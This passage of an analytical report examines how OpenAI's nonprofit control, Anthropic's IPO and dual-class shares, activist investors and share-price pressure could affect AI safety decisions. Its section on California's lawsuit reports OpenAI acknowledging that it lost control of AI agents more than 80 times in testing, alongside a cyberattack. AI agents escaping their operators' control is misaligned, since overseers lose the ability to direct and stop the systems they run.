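| 0% | 66.7% |

A smaller stake would also leave the Foundation less money for its charitable work. But it could make the Foundation a better overseer, because an owner with $200 billion in one company has its own reasons to want a quick launch. The Foundation also has a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. At the October 2025 valuation, that implies a company worth over $5 trillion. OpenAI presents the warrant as a way for the Foundation to share in its success, but Not For Private Gain warns that it could bias the safety committee towards speed.

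Shareholder-rights critics would object more strongly as the Foundation's stake fell, because the Foundation would bear less of the financial cost of its caution. Under the current terms, it could keep full control of a trillion-dollar company with none of its own money at risk.

The overlap between the boards is most troubling when OpenAI Group sells ordinary shares. Such a sale does not require the Foundation's written approval, so OpenAI Group's board can decide on its own. All nine of its directors also have a duty to protect the Foundation's assets. The rule that they consider only the mission on safety issues would not help, because the price of a share is not normally a safety issue.

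In 2026, OpenAI suggested that AI companies give the US government a 5% stake, but it didn't specify where its own shares would come from. If it issued new shares, every owner's stake would shrink slightly, and the Foundation's would fall from 26% to 24.7%. If the Foundation supplied all the shares, its stake would fall to 21% and other investors would lose nothing. The nine directors who sit on both boards would represent both sides in a negotiation over billions of dollars of charitable assets.

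### What a listing could change

OpenAI could list its shares without changing any of these arrangements. Most changes to them would need the Foundation's consent, and some would need California's too.

| Term | Whose approval OpenAI Group would need | Role of the attorneys general |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ordinary shares | Its own board | No specific right to notice |
| The Foundation's sole right to appoint directors | The Foundation | 21 days' notice |
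| The company's mission | The Foundation | 21 days' notice |
| Mission-only rule on safety | The Foundation | Dropping it would break the memorandum unless California agreed |
| Safety committee's powers | The Foundation | Advance notice of material changes |
| Majority of independent directors | Its own board, and probably the Foundation | Dropping it would break the memorandum unless California agreed |

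The memorandum requires a nominating committee made up only of independent directors, which could matter after a listing. OpenAI Group would probably be a controlled company, as Anthropic is, but it could not put Altman on its nominating committee the way Anthropic put a founder on its own.

It is unclear how far OpenAI could narrow the safety committee's powers. The memorandum guarantees that the committee will keep its authority to halt releases, but the same clause allows material changes after notice. California and OpenAI could each cite that clause to support their position.

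The most serious weakness is that the Foundation can give up control of OpenAI without the attorneys general's consent. Its promise to keep control lasts only while it holds the Class N stock, and its board alone decides whether to give that stock up. If new investors made giving up the stock a condition of funding, the Foundation would notify the attorneys general, who would have three weeks to object. To block the move, they would have to persuade a court that the directors were breaching their duty to the charity. Nine of the eleven directors also run the company that this would free from the Foundation's control.

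Nothing public suggests that OpenAI plans to do this. But its draft registration statement is confidential, so investors cannot yet check whether the current terms would remain in place. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract will continue after a listing. Bracy wants the SEC to pause the offering or set conditions on it until OpenAI discloses how the Foundation's powers could affect shareholders.

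### Who has gone to court

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor of OpenAI, sued its leaders, accusing them of abandoning its charitable purpose. The case ended in May 2026 with a finding that he had brought his claims too late. That finding did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their obligations to the charity or whether the restructuring had treated it fairly, so the result is not evidence either way about whether OpenAI's mission is binding.

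The trial was more informative than the verdict because it produced testimony from Kolter and Taylor and details of directors' outside investments. EyesOnOpenAI cited the new evidence when it asked Bonta to reopen his agreement with OpenAI, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

Bonta eventually sued OpenAI over safety rather than the restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, accuses both the Foundation and OpenAI Group of endangering the public and misleading it about safety. It relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to ordinary companies, so the state could have brought much the same case if OpenAI had no nonprofit parent. The suit shows that Bonta is willing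 to confront OpenAI, but it does not yet test the mission-first rule or the committee's powers.

OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The company said it had published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

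California wants court orders to change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misled customer as a violation, but the orders are a greater threat to a company of OpenAI's size.

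The complaint also raises doubts about how well the memorandum keeps California informed. OpenAI had agreed to meet regularly and provide timely information about its operations. Bonta's office accuses it of answering subpoenas with public material and redacted messages, and of withholding details of the incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state's account is right, the attorney general could not get a full list of safety failures even with subpoena powers, and would have little chance of spotting a subtler breach of the mission within 21 days.

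California also has reasons to be lenient. According to the memorandum, OpenAI brings the state thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits, and in the first clause the company commits to keeping its headquarters there. Voters elect the attorneys general of both states, and a future one might care more about those jobs than about enforcing a predecessor's agreement.

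## What activist shareholders could do

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can press OpenAI to be more careful, but an activist shareholder would more often press an AI company to earn more, or sooner. For example, a fund might want a company to release a model that its safety staff have delayed. Such a fund usually starts with cheap, quiet tools and moves on to harsher ones if the directors refuse. At Anthropic, nearly all of these tools fail if the founders stay united. At a listed OpenAI Group, the Foundation could defeat the most important ones, although investors could win some votes that they would lose at Anthropic.

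### Buying a stake and writing letters

An activist can succeed with a small stake. In 2021 the fund Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil and won three seats on its board, because big pension and index funds voted for its candidates.

A large stake in Anthropic would be extraordinarily expensive. Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in Class N shares, which have no general vote. Anthropic's own donation fund holds about another 5%. At most two-thirds of the roughly 17 billion shares are therefore in Class A, or about 11.4 billion. At the offer price, a tenth of those would cost:

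**1.14 billion shares × $83 = about $95 billion**

No activist fund has come close to putting that much into one company. Amazon could sell its stake to an unrelated buyer, and the shares would generally become Class A and gain votes. But the same 49.9% of the general vote would only be split among more shares.

A fund that has bought a stake normally writes to the directors privately, so that they can change course without a public defeat. Directors at either AI company could ignore a letter that complained only about lost profit, so a cleverer letter would appeal to the mission. Fried and Reiter point out that less careful companies will rush to take any profitable opportunity a careful one gives up. The fund could therefore argue that delaying a model's release costs investors money without making anyone safer. Anthropic's founders might agree, because they already believe that the company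 must stay at the front to lead on safety. OpenAI's directors have to ignore lost revenue when they decide a safety question, but they could still consider the claim that a delay makes no one safer. If either company then released the model, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the directors had acted for the mission or given in to the investor.

Activist shareholders can publish a letter to recruit others. SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, asked the bank Morgan Stanley to postpone Anthropic's offering, and on November 10, 2026, it published a letter urging caution about the IPO. Anthropic completed the offering ten days later. Public criticism could still lower the share price or embarrass the founders. At most companies it also carries the threat of a lost vote, but Anthropic's founders do not face that threat while they agree with each other.

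### Proposals and votes against directors

A shareholder proposal is a resolution an investor puts to a vote at the company's annual meeting. Most are advisory, so directors can ignore even a majority vote, though few want to. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2020, an investor must have held at least $25,000 of shares for a year, or a smaller amount for longer, to submit a proposal. If those rules still apply, people who bought shares in Anthropic's offering cannot qualify until November 2027.

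The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote, which lets them defeat any proposal at Anthropic. Their own Class A shares add at least seven percentage points. Lichtenberg quotes the registration statement's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes.

A proposal could do better at OpenAI, where the Foundation's control comes from its right to appoint directors and not from a majority of all votes. If every share has one vote and the Foundation opposes a proposal with its original 26%, the proposal needs just over:

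**50 ÷ 74 = 67.6% of the other shareholders' votes**

That threshold is high, but investors could reach it. The directors would then have to explain in public why they were ignoring most of the company's owners.

A fund can also ask shareholders to vote against directors standing for re-election. At Anthropic, it could target only the three directors elected in the general vote, not the Trust's four. Even if 80% of Class A votes went against Dario Amodei, they would make up only 39.9% of the total, so he would keep his seat. The result would still show how unhappy investors were.

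OpenAI's investors can remove directors by a two-thirds vote but cannot elect them. In October 2025, investors other than Microsoft and the Foundation held only 47% of the shares, so an activist would have needed Microsoft's support to remove any director over the Foundation's objection.

### Running rival candidates

The most serious threat an activist can pose to an ordinary board is to nominate a rival slate of directors against the company's own candidates. This wouldn't work for OpenAI's investors, because the Foundation alone appoints directors. At Anthropic, a fund could run candidates for the three seats filled by the general vote.

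Suppose that the fund owns 10% of the Class A shares. Its share of the general vote is:

**10% × 49.9% = 4.99%**

Suppose also that holders of another 45% of Class A support its candidates, that everyone votes, and that all three seats are up for election while the Class F share exists.

| Situation | The fund's own votes | Votes including its allies | What the fund could win |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four founders oppose it | 5% | 27.4% | Nothing |
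| The founders are deadlocked | 10% | 55% | Up to three of the seven seats |
| The founders' share has lapsed | 10% | 55% | Up to three of the seven seats, probably over three years |

In a deadlock, the founders' votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the fund's influence doubles without it buying more shares. The cheapest way to win would therefore be to lobby the founders. If all seven initially opposed the fund, it would have to persuade four of them to abstain or support it. It would also have to win over many other investors, because the founders personally own about 15% of Class A.

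After the founders' share lapses, the fund would no longer need any founder's support, but directors would then serve staggered three-year terms. If the three seats came up in different years, the fund would need to win three annual elections in a row to fill them all.

Even then, the Trust's four directors could outvote the fund's three. The new directors would see the company's internal safety reports and could argue for the release, but like the founders today, they would be one vote short of the majority needed to order it. An activist with influence over the nominating committee might gain that vote through the Trust's designated seat if employees also wanted the release. The Trust's directors could use their majority to keep the activist's allies off the committee.

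### Bids and lawsuits

An investor who cannot change the board may try to buy the company, or encourage someone else to. A bidder could buy every Class A share on the market and still have less than half of Anthropic's general vote. A merger would also need the board's approval, and at OpenAI it would need the Foundation's.

In February 2025, OpenAI's board unanimously rejected a $97.4 billion bid from a group led by Elon Musk for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled the company. The refusal shows that the structure can stop an unwanted buyer, but it is weak evidence that the mission constrains the board, because the board also had financial reasons to refuse. Musk owned a rival AI company, and investors had valued OpenAI at $157 billion a few months earlier.

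A lawsuit takes far less money than a bid, since holding $2 million of shares is enough to challenge how a listed PBC's directors balanced profit against the mission. But Delaware law makes such a suit very hard to win, so its main value to an activist might be a settlement, or the documents and bad publicity it produces.

### Etsy and Danone

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, listed in 2015 as an ordinary Delaware company. It held a B Corp certificate, which the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. In May 2017 the fund black-and-white Capital, which owned about 2% of Etsy, publicly demanded lower costs and asked the board to consider a sale. On the same day, Etsy replaced its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, and announced job cuts. The board must have made those decisions before the public campaign began, although private pressure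 may have contributed. Etsy cut roughly a fifth of its staff in two rounds that spring and summer.

B Lab's rules required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation to keep its certification, and in November 2017 Etsy gave up the certification instead. Etsy lost both its chief executive and its certification under investor pressure, but the case doesn't show whether public benefit corporation status would have withstood that pressure, because Etsy never adopted it. An activist with a 2% stake could have this much influence partly because Etsy's other shareholders had enough votes to replace the board.

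The French food company Danone had gone further. In June 2020 its shareholders voted by more than 99% to make it an *entreprise à mission*, a French legal status that commits a company to social and environmental goals in its articles. Within months, its share price had fallen well behind those of rivals such as Nestlé. The investment firms Bluebell Capital, which held a very small stake, and Artisan Partners, which held about 3%, called for a change of leadership. On March 14, 2021, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chair and chief executive who had championed the new status.

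Danone kept that status after dismissing Faber, the person most committed to it. The investors had complained mainly about financial performance, so they may not have wanted to abolish the mission. Still, the case shows that a near-unanimous vote for a mission does little to protect the executive who promotes it when the shares do badly.

Both campaigns targeted companies with ordinary boards that investors could replace. Neither would work the same way at Anthropic while its founders agree, or at OpenAI while the Foundation supports its directors. Ben & Jerry's is a closer comparison because its owner had agreed to directors whom investors could not vote out.

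### Ben & Jerry's after the boycott

The independent directors at Ben & Jerry's chose their own successors, so unhappy investors pressured Unilever, the parent company. After the directors announced the end of their Israeli licence in July 2021, at least half a dozen American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Meanwhile, Trian, a fund run by the activist investor Nelson Peltz, was buying Unilever shares. Fried and Reiter report that Peltz met Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, in late 2021 and advised him to end the boycott.

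In June 2022 Unilever handed the Israeli business to the licensee. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July, and Jope announced his retirement in September. The timing suggests that Peltz mattered, but Unilever also faced lawsuits over the boycott, and investors were angry about its failed attempt to buy a consumer-health business from the drug company GSK.

The independent directors sued Unilever, which settled in December 2022 and promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups that the directors' chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. The two sides then quarrelled over her choices, and the directors sued again in November 2024. Fortune reports that the directors also accused Unilever of dismissing Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the brand's political activism.

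In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a separate listed company, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that also counted past service, which disqualified Mittal and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned in January 2026 rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board. Magnum said it would appoint a new independent chair, who would then choose more directors. The former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes, and the case was still open when Fried and Reiter finished their paper in May.

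The boycott ended first, then Unilever's chief executive left, and finally the independent directors left. The independent directors' legal power to protect the brand's mission still exists on paper, but the next directors to hold it will owe their seats to a chair the owner picked.

Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's Foundation are in a much stronger position than Ben & Jerry's independent directors, who could not appoint the company's chief executive and did not control its budget. The Trust and the Foundation choose most or all of their companies' directors. But Magnum emptied Ben & Jerry's protected board without abolishing it, by changing who was eligible to serve. According to Zinner, Anthropic's trustees can renew their one-year terms without limit. Whether anyone could impose a term limit on them depends on the trust agreement.

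### How investors have treated listed PBCs

Veeva Systems, the largest listed PBC before Anthropic's offering, provides the clearest evidence of what public shareholders think of PBCs. In January 2021, about 99% of the votes cast supported its conversion to a PBC. That figure overstates support among outside shareholders because insiders held shares with ten votes each. Lemonade and Warby Parker were already PBCs when they listed, in 2020 and 2021, so public investors could choose whether to buy the shares but never had to approve the change.

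Investors have been much less supportive when campaigners, rather than management, propose becoming a PBC. In 2021 a group of campaigners filed proposals asking large conventional companies to convert, and these typically won only a few per cent of the vote. The contrast suggests that shareholders mostly follow management's recommendation, and that Veeva's vote is weak evidence of how they would react to an expensive decision made for the public's benefit.

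No plaintiff is known to have proved in court that the directors of a PBC, listed or private, struck the wrong balance. Investors in listed PBCs have therefore been comfortable with the form so far, perhaps because it has required little of them.

### The argument over founder control

Critics of Anthropic's structure worry more about the founders' votes than about its PBC status. Dual-class companies give one class of shares more votes than another, usually so that founders can sell most of the company and still control it. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, argue that this becomes more dangerous with time. A brilliant founder may lose energy or judgement, or the industry may change, and nobody can replace them. As founders sell shares, they also lose less money from their own mistakes but keep all the benefits of control, so they have little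 reason to give it up even when everyone else would gain.

The complaint is stronger at Anthropic because its founders will need unusually little equity to keep half the votes. Under the common arrangement of ten votes per founder share, founders need about 9.1% of the equity. Anthropic's founders will need only about 2%, which is what they will have left after their promised donations. Other investors would bear about 98 cents of every dollar that a bad decision cost. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Dario Amodei's personal stake is already one of the smallest of any founder-chief executive to take a company public in recent decades.

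Bebchuk and Kastiel want extra votes to expire after a fixed period, such as ten years, unless the other shareholders agree to renew them. Veeva's charter had such a rule, and its high-vote shares converted to ordinary shares in October 2023, ten years after it listed. Anthropic's founder share also expires, but the timing depends on how many founders remain rather than on a fixed date, so the founders could keep it for decades.

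Defenders can point to how well companies with founder control have performed. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida:

| Ritter's figures | Dual-class | Single-class |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all US IPOs in 2025 | 41% | 59% |
| Three-year return of technology IPOs since 1980, against comparable stocks | About 19 percentage points better | 2.4 points worse |

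About 10% of IPOs over the previous 45 years were dual-class, so the arrangement has become far more common. The returns are good evidence that founder control does not usually ruin investors quickly. They are much weaker evidence that it helps investors, because founders with the most promising companies can demand extra votes and still find buyers. The returns also cover only three years, and Bebchuk and Kastiel expect the damage to come later.

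Anthropic can reply more simply that the arrangement is meant to protect against investor pressure. The Information described the planned extra votes as a way to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Anthropic told buyers about the structure before they paid, and those who disliked it could demand a lower price or buy something else. The small stake that worries shareholder-rights advocates may even help the mission, because someone who owns 2% of a company has less to lose from delaying a profitable model than someone who owns half. The founders would still care about money, though, since each one's shares were worth almost $20 billion at the offer price.

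This reply works only if the founders use their freedom for the mission. Investors who accept lower returns in exchange for greater safety have a legitimate complaint if they get neither the safety nor the forgone returns, and shareholders would have no vote to correct the problem. The Trust is supposed to be the remedy, so shareholder-rights critics and safety advocates both have reason to want a Trust that can resist the founders, even though they would ask it for different things.

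### Protection is not the same as a mission

Founders with enough votes to defeat an activist fund's demand for a hasty release could just as easily defeat a pension fund's proposal for outside safety checks. They could also decide on the hasty release themselves. Protection from activists therefore helps the mission only if the founders care about the mission or someone else can make them follow it.

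The chocolate maker Hershey is fully protected from activists but lacks this kind of restraint. A charitable trust holds roughly 80% of Hershey's votes and can choose every director, so no activist can win an election against it. But Fried and Reiter explain that the trust exists to fund a school with money from the company, so its mission gives it a reason to want more profit, much like any other shareholder. They find the same pattern at the drug company Novo Nordisk, whose controlling foundation spends its income on research and other good causes.

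OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 exposed the opposite weakness. The board cared about its mission and investors could not vote out the directors, but the directors still gave way to pressure from investors and employees. Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit business, learned only minutes before the announcement that the board was dismissing Sam Altman. It then offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, while the investment firm Thrive Capital and others campaigned for his return. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

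## How the share price can move decisions without votes

The OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in November 2023 had money at stake. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. The employees had no vote on the board, but they helped reverse its decision. Anthropic's founders are safe from investors' votes, but a falling share price can still hurt them by making employees poorer, hiring harder and the founders' own fortunes smaller.

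### The offering and the price since

Anthropic's Class A shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Anthropic announced the next day that investors had bought 1.127 billion of them at $83 each, or $93.5 billion in total. The company received $91.6 billion of this before fees, and selling shareholders received the rest. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, also bought $26 billion of Class N shares at the same price in a private sale.

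| Date (2026) | Share price | Compared with the $83 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, opening trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| November 20, close | $88.30 | +6% |
| Low in the week of November 23 | $73.85 | −11% |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| December 4 | About $120 | +45% |

The first day's prices come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The November 20 close comes from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), although Zinner gives $88.91 for that close. The low and the November 30 close come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and the latest figure comes from Forlini.

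Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the first day's close, based on the 13.4 billion outstanding shares that MarketWatch cites from the prospectus. Including options, staff shares not yet delivered and convertible notes would bring the total to roughly 17 billion shares and the value to about $1.65 trillion.

The price rose by about 63% in less than two weeks, from its low to December 4. Much of this movement may have had nothing to do with Anthropic's mission. Stan (2026) notes in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that US share indexes were at seven-month lows on the first day. MarketWatch's commentator blamed the early fall partly on the number of shares that insiders could soon sell.

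### What Anthropic told buyers

Anthropic devoted about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its filing to risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident, and that it could lose customers over its dispute with the Pentagon. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

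Investors also learned that safety concerns could delay products. Sharma reports that Anthropic decides case by case whether to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic would not slow the development of AI on its own. It would accept outside evaluators inside the company but wanted any wider slowdown to cover the whole industry. It also expected to lose to its rivals unless its models could help build their successors. Investors therefore had good reason to expect late releases, but less reason to expect the delay in training that Anthropic announced on November 30.

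Besides warning public shareholders that they would have little say in votes, Anthropic gave them little chance of enforcing the Trust's rules. Sharma reports that Anthropic filed the trust agreement, which had not been public in early October, with its registration statement. To enforce it, outside shareholders must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. The calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own. With 7.73 billion Class A shares outstanding, the cost at the offer price would be about:

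**773 million shares × $83 = $64 billion**

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic wrote so much about risks to investors and so little about risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus for the public. A prospectus has that bias by design, because it is meant to help people decide whether to buy shares.

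### Employees who own shares

Technology companies often pay staff partly in shares, so a fall in the price works like a pay cut. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* points to the chip company Cerebras, whose shares fell sharply in the six months after its listing, hurting employees who had kept theirs.

Suppose Anthropic's shares trade at $120, one employee owns 20,000 of them, and 5,000 employees own that many on average. Anthropic then delays a model for safety reasons, and the share price falls by $18, or 15%. The employee holdings in the first two rows are invented, and the other holdings are approximate real figures.

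| Holder | Shares | Loss when the price falls by $18 |
|---|---|---|
| One employee | 20,000 | $360,000 |
| 5,000 employees | 100 million | $1.8 billion |
| Each founder | 240 million | $4.3 billion |
| Anthropic's donation fund | 847 million | $15 billion |
| All shareholders | 13.4 billion | $241 billion |

The employee's loss is much larger than their proportional share of the sales lost to the delay. If the delay cost Anthropic $1 billion in sales, that share would be only about $1,500. A 15% fall would make sense only if investors thought the delay would let rivals get permanently ahead, or expected many more delays like it. Anthropic could therefore protect its staff by explaining clearly why a delay was necessary and when it would end, if investors believed the explanation.

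Employees also cannot always sell before bad news, because a lock-up agreement can stop existing shareholders from selling for a time after a listing. MarketWatch reports that Anthropic's non-founder directors, officers, and current and former staff could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Other holders' shares become available in stages, including up to 303 million on December 15. Another 1.7 billion become available on the second full trading day after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results, with more to follow over the next year. If Anthropic announced a costly delay alongside those results, the price could fall just before many shareholders had their first chance to sell.

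Some employees wouldn't object to that, because they joined Anthropic for its mission or are already so rich that a 15% loss would change little in their lives. But an executive who expected an angry staff meeting might still prefer a shorter delay, even if nobody had asked for one.

### Recruitment against rivals

A lower price also makes it more expensive to hire people. To offer a researcher $1 million in shares, Anthropic would need 8,333 shares at $120 and 9,804 at $102, about 18% more. Existing staff may be harder to keep, especially if they hold options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price. An option to buy at $80 is worth at least $40 when the shares trade at $120, but could be worth as little as $22 at $102. So when the share price falls 15%, the employee's gain from using the option immediately falls 45%.

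If Anthropic's share price falls, a rival can try to recruit its researchers by offering new equity packages at the rival's own current share price. Losing researchers would slow Anthropic's work, which could lower its share price further. Executives might reasonably fear this enough to release a model sooner than they otherwise would.

The effect can also favour safety. A researcher who cares about the mission may join a company because it delayed a dangerous model, or leave one that released such a model too early. Anthropic has an advantage over OpenAI for now, because its employees can sell unlocked shares on an exchange, while OpenAI's employees must wait for a private sale or a listing.

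### Shares as a way to pay and borrow

Listed companies can use their own shares to buy other businesses. If Anthropic bought a $10 billion company this way, it would need 83.3 million shares at a share price of $120 and 98 million at $102. The extra 14.7 million are only about 0.1% of the shares outstanding, so issuing fewer shares for an acquisition would rarely be a good reason to rush a model.

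Companies can also borrow through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Lenders accept terms that favor the company more when they expect the shares to rise. Mowshowitz attributes an $80 billion accounting loss at Anthropic to such notes, which became more valuable as the company did. The loss did not mean the business was running out of money.

Anthropic has little need to borrow right after its offering. OpenAI has more reason to worry about its valuation because it is still trying to complete a funding round, in which a lower price would dilute the Foundation's stake further.

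### Quarterly results and forecasts

Investors compare results with their expectations, so a profitable company can still disappoint them. Anthropic experienced this before it listed, when its revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. The Information's *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* reported that some people left a private investor meeting thinking the company would need to restrain its valuation target. Finance chief Krishna Rao and other executives later briefed major investors to calm their concerns, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*.

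Nothing in these accounts suggests that Anthropic changed a safety decision in response, but they show that executives spent time reassuring people who could not remove them.

A forecast adds to the pressure because managers have to explain publicly why they missed it. A delay that costs $1 billion may embarrass a company more if it has forecast $25 billion in quarterly revenue than if it has given no forecast. Anthropic could decline to publish short-term forecasts, as Google did when it listed in 2004. Sharma also suggests asking the finance chief before each launch how a 90-day delay would affect cash, forecasts and pay, so that directors know the financial effects before they have to decide whether to delay.

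OpenAI faces some of this pressure without a listing. Forlini cites a report that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below internal expectations. Such reports can discourage the investors OpenAI is asking for money.

### The founders' fortunes and their donations

At $120 a share, each founder's stake in Anthropic is worth about $29 billion. Sharma reports that under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans can go ahead. Dario Amodei, a founder and the chief executive, therefore has a large financial interest in decisions he helps to make. However, if the case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already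 create similar risks, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report.

The founders' promise to give away 80% of their wealth weakens this interest but does not remove it. In the example, a founder who kept 20% of the shares would lose about $860 million, while the causes due to receive the rest would lose about $3.5 billion. Someone who expected those donations to save lives could feel a moral as well as a selfish reason to protect the share price. Anthropic's own donation fund creates a similar incentive.

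A founder who thinks this way should also count the harm a dangerous model could do, including to the share price. But that risk is harder to measure than the share price, which founders can check every morning. Their own experts may disagree about whether the chance of a disaster is one in a hundred or one in a million.

### How the price could affect the employee vote

Employees other than the co-founders vote if the nominating committee rejects the Trust's choice for its designated board seat. If the Trust nominated someone who supports a long delay, and employees expected the delay to lower the share price by 15%, a typical employee in the example would have $360,000 at stake.

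Most employees might still vote their conscience, because one vote is unlikely to decide the result. If an employee had a one-in-a-thousand chance of casting the deciding vote, voting for the Trust's nominee would cost them only $360 in expectation. The share price is more likely to influence employees through the campaign before the vote. Founders could warn that colleagues would leave and that a weaker company would have less influence over AI safety. Employees might accept this argument more readily if acting on it also protected their savings.

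Employees' conflict of interest should weaken as lock-ups end, because those who have sold most of their shares have less to lose from a delay. New recruits with recent share grants may feel the conflict more strongly. The trustees would have a better chance of persuading staff if they explained their concerns before a dispute, since an employee who first hears of a safety problem on the day the share price falls may suspect that the trustees are exaggerating it.

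### The argument that missions drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called the way markets can pull a company away from its owners' ethical values "amoral drift". For example, many shareholders might oppose pollution but still sell their shares to a buyer who plans to pollute, because no single shareholder's refusal would stop the purchase.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, applies the idea to AI companies with unusual structures. It argues that taking power away from investors does not remove the profit motive, which can still influence a mission body through the people who staff it. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, drew a similar lesson from OpenAI's 2023 crisis. He argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* that the profit motive is hard to restrain even with creative structures, and that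 directors who are independent of investors do not necessarily care about the public. Directors who oversee safety also need to be close enough to the technology to understand it while staying independent enough of its developers to challenge them.

Anthropic designed the Trust to "minimize" the trustees' exposure to the company's financial performance, according to a filing quoted by the Associated Press. But the trustees choose directors who may own shares, and those directors depend on executives and researchers who almost certainly do. If these people all say that a delay would drive away the best staff, the trustees may agree to a shorter one without anyone acting dishonestly. Cuéllar's move from the Trust to a senior job at Anthropic shows how close overseer and company can be. They are even closer at OpenAI, because most of the Foundation's directors also run OpenAI Group.

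The argument that the profit motive gradually makes a company less cautious explains why a governance structure might fail, but it can also be made to fit evidence against it. If a company delays a model, a proponent can say the delay would have been longer without the profit motive. The argument is testable only if it predicts that decisions will become less cautious as people's financial interests grow.

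### The reply from cash and fair warning

Defenders can answer that a rich company with well-informed investors has unusual freedom to refuse revenue. The proceeds of the offering and the cash that Mowshowitz found in the filing total about $248 billion, so a delay that cost Anthropic $1 billion would use up about 0.4% of that. Anthropic has promised to buy enormous amounts of computing power, so much of the money is not spare, but one late model would not endanger the company.

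Anthropic has also warned that it might withhold a model, so people who bought shares after reading the warning have weak grounds to complain if it does. The share price should fall less if investors already expect the delay. If they thought there was an 80% chance of a delay that would reduce the company's value by 15%, confirming it would lower the price by only about 3%.

This is a good answer to the fear that Anthropic must release dangerous models to survive. It is less convincing about personal wealth, because the company's cash does not repay employees whose shares have fallen. Anthropic could make up the loss with extra pay, and in the example, replacing the whole $1.8 billion would take less than 1% of its cash. But the delay would then cost shareholders twice, through the lower share price and the extra pay, and they could not vote to stop it.

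### Data that could separate the two views

Price movements around safety announcements are the first useful data. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes an industry waiting for a clear market signal on whether safety measures raise or lower a company's value. One announcement is unlikely to provide that signal. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on November 30, the day it announced its training delay. That rise is hard to reconcile with a large investor revolt, but it doesn't show that investors liked the delay, because the rally had started earlier. AiSeek cites CNBC's report that the shares had also risen by more than 10% in the previous session.

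Researchers would need to compare Anthropic with similar companies over many announcements. On December 4, Anthropic's shares were roughly flat, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell by 12% after the report about OpenAI's revenue. A safety announcement by Anthropic that day might have seemed to have no effect, even though its shares did much better than CoreWeave's.

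The company's response to a fall in its share price matters more than the fall itself. The table shows what an observer would expect under each view.

| Public data | If profit motives are eroding the mission | If cash and warnings protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Price falls after safety announcements | Later delays become shorter or rarer, without better safety evidence | Later decisions follow the safety evidence, whatever the price did |
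| Departures after lock-ups end | Safety staff leave at an unusual rate and say that commercial pressure overruled them | Safety staff leave at about the same rate as other staff |
| Changes to executive pay | More pay depends on revenue, launch dates or the share price | Pay does not punish delays, or depends partly on safety |

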